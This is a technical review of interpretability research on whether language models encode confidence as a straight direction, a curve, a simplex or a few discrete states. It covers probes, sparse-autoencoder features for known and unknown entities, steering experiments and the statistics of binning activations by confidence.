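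A more sensitive test is to train a linear probe to separate middling confidence from both extremes. This is impossible if the activations lie on a straight line, because a single cut always leaves one extreme on the same side as the middle. If they lie on an arc, a flat boundary can separate the middle from both ends. A probe could also separate three compact groups at the corners of a triangle, so this test can detect a bend but cannot show that the representation is continuous.

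Some apparent evidence of curvature is also ambiguous. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish μ = 300 from μ = 350 and found that it did worse on pairs of values further from these. They interpret this as evidence that no single direction works everywhere. But accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. Even if the values lay on a straight line, a probe with its threshold at 325 would put 400 and 450 on the same side and score 50%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so measuring it would show whether the direction also fails.

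### When several dimensions form one feature

A bent path takes up at least two dimensions, but so do two unrelated quantities that each have a straight direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They look for a rotation of the activations that splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The representation is reducible, and so not truly multi-dimensional, if some rotation achieves either of these:

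- **Independence.** Knowing a gives no information about b. The researchers measure how close a representation comes to this by the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations.
- **A mixture.** The points come from separate groups, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as when a and b are never active together. To detect this, they look for the thin, flat band that contains the largest share of the points.

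A circle fails both conditions, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values, and no thin band contains most of the points. Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for the days of the week and the months of the year.

No one appears to have applied these tests to confidence, although they would help distinguish a curve from two separate features. A semicircular confidence code would be irreducible, because a point's position along the line between the ends determines its distance from that line. If a model instead had one direction for unclear questions and another for missing knowledge, and the two varied independently, the tests would classify them as two one-dimensional features.

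### Separate directions for separate doubts

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, argue that models have many directions for uncertainty. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's next token would be correct, using 16 sets of questions that ranged from trivia to programming. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe directions from different sets were almost all close to orthogonal. Most probes worked on new questions from their own set but were near chance on the other sets. The exceptions were mostly probes that worked on other sets about the same subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, probes trained on three different sets of math problems worked on one another's questions.

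The low cosine similarities are weak evidence of separate codes. Suppose each probe's weights are the sum of a shared vector s and a second vector, three times as long, that reflects quirks of that probe's training set. If these second vectors are orthogonal to s and to one another, the cosine similarity between two probes is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though both contain s. The probes' failure to transfer is stronger evidence, and it fits the gap between trivia and math that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found. But Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, so a probe could fail because its threshold didn't suit the new questions. They also trained the probes on correctness labels, so some of their "types of uncertainty" may be signs that a question is hard for reasons specific to one dataset.

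In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) divided uncertainty by cause instead of by dataset, into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they collected words that express doubt and words that express certainty. They traced each word's unembedding direction back to a middle layer, using the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final one. They then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one vector per category.

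The researchers chose the four categories in advance, and the last step of their method makes the vectors orthogonal, so neither the number of vectors nor their orthogonality is a finding. A preliminary check provides better evidence that models distinguish these causes. It used pairs of similar prompts to create each kind of doubt without naming it. The difference in activations corresponded to words such as "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable" for missing information. Adding the vectors to a model's activations also made it hesitate over simple questions.

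Braun and colleagues combined the four coordinates with token entropy to predict wrong answers in three reasoning models. The average AUC was 0.711, compared with 0.696 for the best existing method they tested. Much of the score comes from entropy, so this comparison doesn't show that four directions are better than one.

Their token-by-token display shows why kinds of doubt are different from levels of confidence. It converts the four coordinates into shares that add up to 1, so it shows the relative size of each kind of doubt but not the total amount. When Qwen3.5 discussed whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, the largest share moved from missing information to ambiguity and then to conflicting evidence. A token with a 90% share of ambiguity could come from a model with slight doubts or serious ones. Within each category, the amount of doubt could still follow a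 straight line, a curve or a few steps.

Different measures of confidence can also give different directions, and how much they differ depends on the model, even within one family. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, built two difference-of-means vectors from activations immediately after a model's answer. One contrasted the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence with the 100 lowest, and the other did the same for token probability. In Gemma 4 31B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 across layers 31 to 40 (roughly 61 to 70 degrees apart). In Gemma 3 27B, the similarity was about 0.80 at layer 32 (37 degrees).

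Kumaran then took Gemma 4's vectors for stated confidence and token probability, removed from each the part that lay along the other, and steered with what remained. Both remainders changed how often the model later withheld its answer, so each vector contains something that affects behaviour and that the other lacks. Lowering confidence along the stated-confidence remainder clearly increased abstention, while raising it had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma 4 already abstained rarely. The result suggests that stated confidence and token probability are separate quantities in this model, but it doesn't show that either needs more than one direction.

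If one score merges several kinds of doubt, as Shi and colleagues warn, straight directions can still produce a curve. Let a and b be the amounts of two kinds of doubt, with directions v_a and v_b. The mean activation at overall confidence c is then

m + E[a | c]·v_a + E[b | c]·v_b

where E[a | c] is the average amount of the first kind at that level of confidence. Imagine that slight doubts mostly come from ambiguous wording and serious ones from missing knowledge. As confidence falls, the mean first moves along v_a and then turns towards v_b. The path bends although both parts of the code are linear. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the same bend among questions that involve only one kind of doubt.

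### Belief as a position between alternatives

A model choosing among three possible answers could store a probability for each of them. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every possible belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete uncertainty in the middle. The general name for this shape is a simplex. With more alternatives it has more corners and more dimensions. If μ_k is the activation for certainty about alternative k, and p_k is its probability, then

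h = p_1 μ_1 + p_2 μ_2 + p_3 μ_3

The corners are discrete, but the model can be anywhere between them.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested for this structure with letter sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. Someone who sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each hidden state. The researchers gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters and trained linear probes to predict those probabilities from the activations. Across 40 processes, the best R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled probabilities failed.

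Some of the probes' success may come from simpler information. For three of four example processes, they also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. Steering gave stronger evidence: when Balcells and colleagues changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The researchers chose processes with distinctive shapes and low randomness, so the result may not hold for other processes.

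Simplexes are harder to find in ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden states in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped sparse features from Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a simplex. In five of them, position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed this test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and steering didn't clearly separate most real groups from random ones. The corners seemed to represent properties such as grammatical person and formality, not answers to a question or levels of confidence.

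If models do store candidate answers in this way, confidence would be hard to read with a linear probe, because it rises towards every corner. In a triangle where all three answers are equally common and beliefs are spread symmetrically, the confident cases and the unsure cases both have their average activation at the centre. The difference of means is then zero, and a linear regression for confidence has an R² of 0. The linear probes for confidence that do work must therefore use something else, such as an uneven spread of beliefs or a separate estimate of whether the chosen answer is right. That estimate has only two alternatives, right and wrong, so its simplex is a straight line, which is the same as a linear code.

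## The case for discrete states

Some of a model's behaviour under uncertainty is all-or-nothing. The model either answers a question or declines, so it may need only a few states, such as "known" and "unknown". The best evidence for this idea comes from features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names. However, these features track recognition rather than confidence, and no study appears to have directly observed confidence taking a few fixed values.

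### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched dictionaries of sparse features for any that were active at the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse. The score for a known-entity feature was

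s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

and the score for an unknown-entity feature was the same difference with the sign flipped. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity.

The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

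These features also affect refusals. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of them, and removing that direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. The dictionaries came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse questions, so the later chat training probably reused an existing recognition mechanism. Adding the direction also made later layers attend less to the entity's name, particularly in the parts of the model that retrieve facts about it. Recognition may therefore act as a switch that allows retrieval.

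The refusal experiment needed added vectors about twice as long as a typical activation, so its results don't show how the model behaves within its normal range. The features also had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the prompt was "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

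### A refusal that recognition suppresses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's feed-forward networks with 30 million sparse features and traced how these influenced one another on particular prompts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activated this group, so Haiku seems to refuse by default.

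On the Michael Jordan question, features representing known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. Strengthening the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

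The same circuit may explain some confident mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal. Recognising a name is therefore different from knowing the answer to a question about it. Even if recognition had only two states, confidence in the answer could vary smoothly within the "recognised" state, depending on the question.

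Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit they describe is probably only part of the mechanism.

### How competition could produce two states

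Suppression alone does not produce a discrete code. Let r be the strength of the recognition features and u the strength of the "can't answer" features. If recognition suppresses refusal but not the other way round, a simple model is

u = max(0, b − w·r)

where b is the default level of u and w is the strength of the suppression. As r rises, u falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at r = b/w. Well-known names would all give u = 0, but half-familiar ones would give values in between.

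Mutual suppression comes closer to a discrete code. Suppose that at every layer each side loses half the strength of the other:

r(new) = max(0, r − ½u)

u(new) = max(0, u − ½r)

As long as recognition (r) and refusal (u) both stay above zero, the difference between them grows by 50% per layer. A half-familiar name that starts at r = 0.6 and u = 0.4 moves to 0.4 and 0.1 after one layer, then to 0.35 and 0 after the second. A famous name that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 reaches 0.85 and 0 after one layer. Refusal is then zero for both names, but recognition is still graded, at 0.35 for the half-familiar name and 0.85 for the famous one.

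To remove the remaining grading, the larger of r and u must also grow towards a maximum. If each further layer multiplied r by 1.5 up to a maximum of 1, the famous name would reach 1 after one layer and the half-familiar name after three. After that, r and u would no longer reflect how close they had been at the start, so the code would be truly discrete.

Psychologists and neuroscientists use similar competition in models of human decisions. According to *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* (2020), most researchers who build such models derive confidence from the graded balance of evidence between the two sides. Confidence can vary smoothly even when a decision has a single clear winner.

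The idea that recognition and refusal suppress each other in language models is an inference. Lindsey and colleagues report that recognition suppresses refusal. They do not report that refusal suppresses recognition, or that either has an upper limit.

### Whether the features have only two values

Ferrando and colleagues' method could make a smooth code look binary in two ways. First, they discarded entities on which the model got exactly one fact right, which were the most likely to produce intermediate activations. Second, their score counts only whether a feature is active, so a feature at 1% of its maximum strength counts the same as one at full strength.

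The dictionaries introduce a threshold of their own. To compute a feature's activation, they first take a weighted sum z of the model's activation, then apply a function called JumpReLU:

a = z if z > θ, and a = 0 otherwise

If z were spread evenly between 0 and 2 across many names and the threshold θ were 1, half the names would have a = 0 and the other half would have values between 1 and 2. A histogram of a would have a wide gap between 0 and 1 even though z varies smoothly. Anyone looking for discrete states should therefore examine z, or the model's own activations, before the threshold is applied.

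Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the known-entity feature was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity feature on 53%, so at least 41% activated neither. That share was at least 23% in the larger Gemma 2 model and about 11% in Llama 3.1 8B. If a model had exactly two states and these features detected them reliably, every title would activate one or the other. The titles that activated neither could belong to a third state, or lie in the middle of a continuous range where both features fall below their thresholds. The features could also be imperfect detectors.

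The Haiku results point more clearly towards grading, though they cover only a few prompts. The features involved don't seem to be simply on or off. None of the known-answer features were active for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and Haiku's answer was that it couldn't name his papers with confidence. Some were weakly active for Karpathy and more strongly active for Jordan. Activating the known-answer features more strongly on the Batson question also had a stronger effect. Some of the "can't answer" features stayed weakly active even for Jordan.

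In a separate experiment on an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues searched for features whose activation level differed between right and wrong answers. The best one predicted errors with an AUC of 0.732 and was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. They describe this search as a method for continuous features and the earlier one as a method for binary features. The AUC can't confirm that the feature is continuous, because a feature with two levels could have the same AUC.

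### A jump at the boundary between categories

A representation can vary smoothly within categories and still jump between them. In people, this pattern is called categorical perception, and they often find two sounds or colours easier to tell apart when a category boundary lies between them. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters for a similar effect, using numbers on either side of 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit.

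Cacioli placed each number in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged its activations over four sentences. The next step was to measure the distance between every pair of averages and compare the distances with two predictions:

smooth: d(x, y) = |log x − log y|

with a boundary: d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y lie on opposite sides

The warping measure is how much better the second prediction matches the ranking of the actual distances. The table shows the change in rank correlation, averaged over the layers in the main analysis. Each range covers the six models.

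| Boundary tested | Values used | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (extra digit) | 4 to 20 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 100 (extra digit) | 70 to 130 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| 15 (no extra digit) | 11 to 19 | Negative in all six |
| 150 (no extra digit) | 130 to 170 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| About 22°C (cold to hot) | −20°C to 100°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |

The effect at 10 and 100 is fairly convincing because it is much weaker or absent at the control numbers. Token count doesn't fully explain it, since the two Llama models in the study use one token each for 9 and 10 and still show the effect. This is evidence that language models can represent an ordered quantity with a jump at a category boundary.

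However, the representation is mostly graded. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. Even at 2.3 times, it would account for only about 13% of the path from 4 to 20. Under a discrete code with two states, almost all the distance would be in that one step. Cacioli's measure detects extra distance across the boundary, but it doesn't test whether variation within each category is missing. It also uses averages, so it can't show whether there is a gap between individual activations on either side of the boundary.

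None of the six models showed extra distance between cold and hot, which makes it harder to extend the finding to confidence. The wording of a question doesn't change when a model's chance of answering correctly passes 50%, so confidence is more like the change from cold to hot than the change from 9 to 10, which adds a digit. Cacioli cautions that the boundary between cold and hot is vague and that a sharper distinction in meaning might produce a jump. A researcher who reads activations at a written confidence rating might still find a jump between 99% and 100%, but the extra digit could be the cause.

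### When the labels create the categories

Whether a question has an answer also seems to be a binary property. The SelfAware dataset contains 2,338 answerable questions, mostly factual, and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as questions about the future or matters of opinion. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distinguishes the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so always guessing the larger class gives 50%.

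The clean division into two apparent states may only mean that few questions fell in the middle, as with Ji and colleagues' plots of their most and least doubtful questions. The dataset labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, with no degrees in between, and the two kinds come from different sources and differ in style and subject.

The positions of individual questions are more informative. Along the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, the two groups' averages are about 3.2 units apart, and each group has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If both groups are roughly bell-shaped, a histogram of all the questions would have two peaks, with a dip between them that falls less than 10% below the smaller peak. The dip would be deeper along the probe's direction, which separates the groups better. Neither histogram would show whether the two peaks came from the model or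 from the choice of questions.

Llama's behaviour also matches these supposed states poorly. It declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and it declined 27% of the answerable ones. A small Qwen model classified the replies, so these figures may contain some errors. The unanswerable questions that Llama tried to answer lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined, so the probe is not detecting the state that determines whether Llama refuses.

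Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, divide a model's knowledge of each question into five categories, using its answers and not its activations. They sample 100 answers using 20 paraphrases of the question and run a series of statistical tests to find which answers, if any, are clearly more common than the rest. For a question with three options, the categories are:

- **Consistent correct.** The right answer is the single most common one.
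- **Conflicting correct.** Two answers are about equally common, and one of them is right.
- **Absent.** All three answers are about equally common, or most replies are invalid.
- **Conflicting wrong.** Two answers are about equally common, and both are wrong.
- **Consistent wrong.** A wrong answer is the single most common one.

These categories contain information that a single uncertainty score can miss. Xiao and colleagues point out that answer probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 have almost the same entropy as 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 (about 1.37 bits), even though only the second set has a clear favourite.

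The boundaries between the categories depend on the tests and the number of answers sampled. Suppose 100 valid answers are divided between two options. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and no correction for repeated testing, a split of 59 to 41 counts as consistent, but 58 to 42 counts as conflicting. With 1,000 answers, 527 to 473 is enough to count as consistent. The model is the same in both cases, so the cutoff can't mark a boundary between two of its internal states. Xiao and colleagues found that the assignments settled after about 100 samples, possibly because few questions lie close to a boundary, but this doesn't make the categories natural.

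The five categories could still be useful labels for a study of activations if the study also recorded the original answer frequencies. If the model has discrete states that match the categories, activations should differ between categories but not vary with the frequencies within each one. Two of the categories, consistent correct and consistent wrong, might share a state, because the model's uncertainty can be the same in both and they differ only in whether the answer is correct.

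### A stored state or a threshold at the output

Research on people offers a more direct way to compare the two views. In *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* (2016), Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo asked nine people to judge whether each of two signals was above or below a reference value. The second signal was above the reference if the first judgement was right and below it if the first judgement was wrong, so people who were surer of their first answer should have leaned more towards "above" in the second. The researchers compared a Bayesian observer, whose lean varies continuously with the probability that the first answer was right, with an observer who has only a few levels of confidence. The observer with two or three levels predicted people's choices better. The researchers also used simulated data to check that their method could distinguish the two kinds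 of observer, and studies of language models could sensibly start with the same check. But a Bayesian observer uses probabilities perfectly, so its poorer predictions don't rule out a continuous sense of confidence that people use imperfectly.

The main objection to the discrete view is that a model can store confidence on a continuous scale and apply a threshold only when it has to act. Researchers who model human confidence ratings routinely make this assumption. In the software package *dynConfiR* (2026), every model first produces a continuous confidence value c and then compares it with a set of thresholds. The reported level is

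C = 1 + (number of thresholds below c)

so two thresholds turn a smooth scale into three ratings. A language model can have an effective threshold without storing one anywhere. In the Batkin example, one set of features promoted the name of a sport and another promoted an apology. If the model writes whichever first token has the higher probability, a tiny change in the balance between the two sets can switch the whole reply from an answer to a refusal. Behaviour that jumps under steering could arise in the same way.

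The two explanations predict different activations before the decision. If a threshold is responsible, questions just on either side of it should have nearly identical activations. If the model has discrete states, the activations should form groups with a gap between them, even when the test includes many questions of middling confidence. Ordinary variation between questions could fill the gap, so a smooth distribution would be weaker evidence for a threshold than a clear gap would be for discrete states.

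The test has to use activations from well before the output. Near the last layer, answers and refusals may separate just because the model is about to produce different words. The entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded would be good first test cases. The model got only one fact right about each of them, so if the code is graded, most of them should fall between the known and unknown groups.

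## Grouping activations by confidence quantile

A line, a curve and a set of states differ most in where they put questions of middling confidence, and many of the experiments described so far left those questions out. One way to include them is to rank all the questions by confidence, cut the ranking into equal-sized groups and compare the groups' average activations. Economists summarise data the same way and call the result a binscatter. In *On Binscatter*, Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019) work out what such a summary can show and warn that very different data sets can have identical bin averages. This is also the main problem with using the method on confidence.

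### The procedure

1. Choose a confidence measure, a layer and a token position, and record one activation h for each question.
2. Set aside some of the questions for testing.
3. Rank the rest from least to most confident and cut the ranking into J quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of questions. With J = 10 the bins are deciles.
4. Compute the centroid of each bin, μ_j = (1/n_j) Σ h_i, where the sum runs over the n_j questions in bin j.
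5. On the questions set aside, check whether the centroids lie on a straight line, how far apart neighbouring ones are, and how individual activations spread around them.

The first step allows many combinations of layer and token position. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at 22 layers, mostly between layers 20 and 35, and at several token positions, including control positions where they expected no effect. Anyone who draws a path of centroids for every combination will probably find one that looks tidy by chance. It is safer to choose the layer and position from earlier steering results, or from the training questions alone.

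*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) shows one way to do the averaging, although it groups activations by answer (such as "Argentina") instead of by confidence. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt after every layer, and built the centroids only from questions about half of the subjects. Splitting by subject is stricter than splitting at random, because questions about the same subject can't end up in both halves. They also set aside replies that hedged, refused or named two answers, which made up as much as 8.7% of the total, depending on the model. A study of confidence should keep these replies where possible, because they probably include many of the least confident cases.

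Held-out data matter more here than in an ordinary binscatter because activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose an activation has 4,000 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a bin. The centroid of 100 activations then typically misses the true mean by √(4,000/100), or about 6.3, which could easily exceed the distance between the most and least confident groups. These errors also bend the path between centroids. If confidence had no effect, each step from one centroid to the next would turn about 120 degrees from the step before, because the two steps share a centroid and an error in it shifts them in opposite directions. Researchers can correct for this by computing one step from half of the questions and the next step from the other half. The errors are then independent and average out in the dot product of the two steps.

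### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Centroids | Activations in a middle bin |
|---|---|---|
| Linear code | In order on a straight line | One group, around the middle of the line |
| Curved code | In order along a bent path | One group, around a point on the path |
| Discrete code | At or between the states, possibly in a straight row | A few groups, in the same places as in other bins |

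Only the last column separates the discrete code from the other two, a limitation that Bassi and Tomar noted for their own centroids.

A linear code does not predict evenly spaced centroids, because equal-sized bins rarely cover equal ranges of confidence. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its answer a probability of at least 0.99 in 1,470 of 1,800 test cases. If these 1,800 cases were split into deciles, eight of the ten would lie entirely at or above 0.99. Under a code that is linear in probability, their centroids would fall within the last hundredth of the path, and someone who looked only at the spacing might mistake them for a single "confident" state. Plotting each centroid against the average confidence in its bin avoids this mistake.

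To test whether the path through the bin averages is straight, Cattaneo and colleagues use a confidence band, which has a 95% chance of containing the whole path. They point out that it is invalid to draw a separate 95% confidence interval around each average and reject the linear code if no line passes through all of them. With ten independent bins, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, even if the code is perfectly linear. A band for ten independent averages extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of each average, rather than 1.96.

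Their method handles one outcome at a time, so a researcher would first have to reduce each activation to a few coordinates. One could be its position along the line between the end centroids, and another its signed distance from that line toward the middle centroid of the training data. On held-out questions, the second coordinate should average zero in every bin if the code is linear and rise in the middle bins if it is curved, though three discrete states can also produce that rise.

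### Two states that look like a line

In a hypothetical model, activations vary along one direction and there are only two states, at −1 and +1. Ordinary differences between questions spread the activations around each state with a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of a bin's questions in the upper state, p, rises evenly from the least confident bin to the most confident.

A bin has mean p·(+1) + (1 − p)·(−1) = 2p − 1, and its variance has two parts. The spread within each state contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The mixing of the states contributes 4p(1 − p), because the states are 2 apart and a yes-or-no variable with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The table compares these values with those of a linear code that has the same bin means and the same spread between questions.

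| Share in upper state (p) | Bin mean, either code | Variance, two states | Variance, linear code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The centroids are the same in every row, so no analysis of centroids could distinguish the two codes, however many questions it used. In the middle bin, however, 98.8% of individual activations lie within 0.5 of the centroid under the linear code, compared with only 0.6% under the two-state code.

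Neuroscientists have argued for years over a similar problem. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of some parietal neurons rises smoothly while a monkey makes a difficult decision. The same average could arise if the rate jumped once per trial, at a time that varied between trials. *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"* (Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues, 2016) objected to a report of such jumps. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024) used simultaneous recordings from many neurons to follow single trials and found support for gradual change.

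Individual trials don't always show whether a signal ramps or steps, though. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* fitted both a ramp and a step to each trial of a dopamine signal. The ramp fitted better in about half the trials and the step in the other half, and the researchers favoured ramps on other grounds. This ambiguity is another reason to begin with simulated data, as Gorea and colleagues did, although it isn't evidence about how language models work.

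### When the confidence measure is noisy

The linear column of the table assumes that every question in a bin has the same confidence. In practice, the measure that researchers use to rank questions differs from whatever the model stores. For example, they might rank questions by the model's accuracy over 20 sampled runs. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its measured accuracy will have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from sampling alone. The bin around 50% will therefore include many questions on which the true chance is 40% or 60%.

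This widens the middle bins under a linear code too. Let the model's stored confidence be c*, and let the position along the direction be 2c* − 1 plus the usual spread. The variance in a bin is then

4·Var(c*) + 0.04

If the measure is so poor that c* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the middle bin, the variance is 4/12 + 0.04, or about 0.37. Two states give about the same variance when 9% of the questions are in one state and 91% are in the other. A large variance in the middle bins is therefore weak evidence of discrete states. The shape of the distribution is better evidence, because in this example the linear code gives a broad plateau and the two states give two peaks. Statistical tests can check whether the dip between two peaks is deeper than chance would produce.

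Even real states may not produce two peaks. When two equally common, bell-shaped groups have the same standard deviation, their combined histogram has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the worked example, the centres are ten standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.2, they would be only two standard deviations apart, and the histogram would have a single peak.

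A noisy measure of confidence also makes a curve look straighter than it is, because it mixes questions from different parts of the arc in one bin, which pulls the bin's centroid towards the inside of the bend. On a semicircle of radius 1, the middle of the arc is 1 unit from the straight line between the ends, but a bin that contained all levels of confidence equally would have its centroid only 0.64 units from that line. If the code is linear, the centroids stay on a straight line however noisy the measure is.

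### How many bins, and where to cut

More bins reveal finer bends but leave fewer questions in each, so the centroids become noisier. Cattaneo and colleagues show that the best number of bins for estimating the average grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of observations, so eight times as many questions justify twice as many bins. They criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins, which may be too few to reveal a bend. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019), which documents their software, describes a command that calculates the number of bins from the data.

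That rule is for estimating averages, and looking for two peaks requires larger bins. With 3,000 questions, 50 bins hold 60 questions each, which gives a ragged histogram, while ten bins hold 300 each. A researcher can use many bins for the centroids and a few wide ones for the histograms, as long as the wide bins don't cover so much of the confidence range that a continuous code also spreads out inside them.

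The alternative to equal-count bins is equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. These make the spacing of the centroids easier to interpret, but the number of cases per bin can be very uneven. In the Qwen example above, the top bin would hold 1,665 of the 1,800 cases, leaving 135 for the other nine. With equal-count bins, the same bin covers different probabilities in different models. A probability of 0.95 falls in the bottom two deciles for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but in the top two for the 0.5-billion-parameter version, which never reached 0.99.

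Bins can also differ in more than confidence. Cacioli asked models which of two numbers was larger and measured confidence by the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. In five of the six models, the gap was larger for pairs that crossed a digit boundary than for pairs that were equally far apart on a log scale but did not cross one. Grouping these questions by confidence would therefore put more boundary-crossing pairs in the top bins, and part of the path between centroids would reflect digit boundaries rather than confidence.

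A common correction is to regress the unwanted property out of both variables and then bin what remains. Cattaneo and colleagues show that this can distort the path when the property correlates with the ranking variable and the true path is not straight, which is exactly the case that matters for detecting a curve. They recommend estimating everything in one regression. Applied to activations and topics, it would be

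h_i = (mean of question i's bin) + (effect of its topic) + error

### Tied values

Equal-sized bins are impossible when many questions have the same confidence value. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that 68.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings are exactly 100. If those ratings are split into deciles, the edges at 10%, 20% and 30% fall below 100 and the other six inner edges equal 100. Software that discards duplicate edges then returns at most four bins, the largest of which holds about 70% of the questions.

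Forcing the data into ten equal bins is worse, because the software has to divide the tied questions arbitrarily, and the top six bins then contain only ratings of 100. If the division is random, the centroids of those six bins will coincide apart from sampling error, which looks as if the model has reached a fixed confident state. If the division follows file order and the file is sorted by subject, the six centroids will differ by subject even though the stated confidence is identical.

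Most confidence measures produce ties. The ratings in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study can take only ten values, one for each verbal class. Sampled accuracy from 20 runs has 21 possible values. Semantic entropy has at most 42 when it is calculated from the share of ten sampled answers that have each meaning, and all questions with unanimous answers tie at 0. Token probability produces far fewer ties, but it measures something different.

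The simplest solution is to keep tied questions together and accept bins of unequal size, with one bin for each common value. A researcher could also ask for a rating and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. This would separate questions where the model was certain to write 100 from those where it nearly wrote 90. Using token probability to break ties in stated confidence is riskier, because a second measure would then determine the order of the top bins.

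### Why bins cannot discover states

The analyst chooses the number of groups and the boundaries between them, so splitting a confidence ranking into deciles produces ten groups whatever the model does. *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (2025) sorts questions by the entropy of a model's answers into low (below 0.5), medium (0.5 to 1.5) and high (above 1.5), with 60, 97 and 51 questions. The model preferred the right option early and consistently in the low group, revised its preference somewhat in the medium group and switched often in the high group. These groups are useful for describing different parts of the range, but they would look much the same if switching increased smoothly with entropy, so they are not evidence of three kinds of uncertainty.

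Centroids can hint at discrete states if the confidence measure has almost no noise. Suppose a model has two states, at −1 and +1, and every question below the 35th percentile of confidence is in the lower state, with the rest in the upper. The first three decile centroids then sit at −1, the fourth at 0 (because half its questions are in each state) and the other six at +1. A noisier measure ranks some questions on the wrong side of the 35th percentile, so the jump becomes a slope. The same model could therefore show a step with one measure and a straight line with another. Even a step doesn't prove that the states are discrete, because a continuous code compressed near its two ends would look almost the same.

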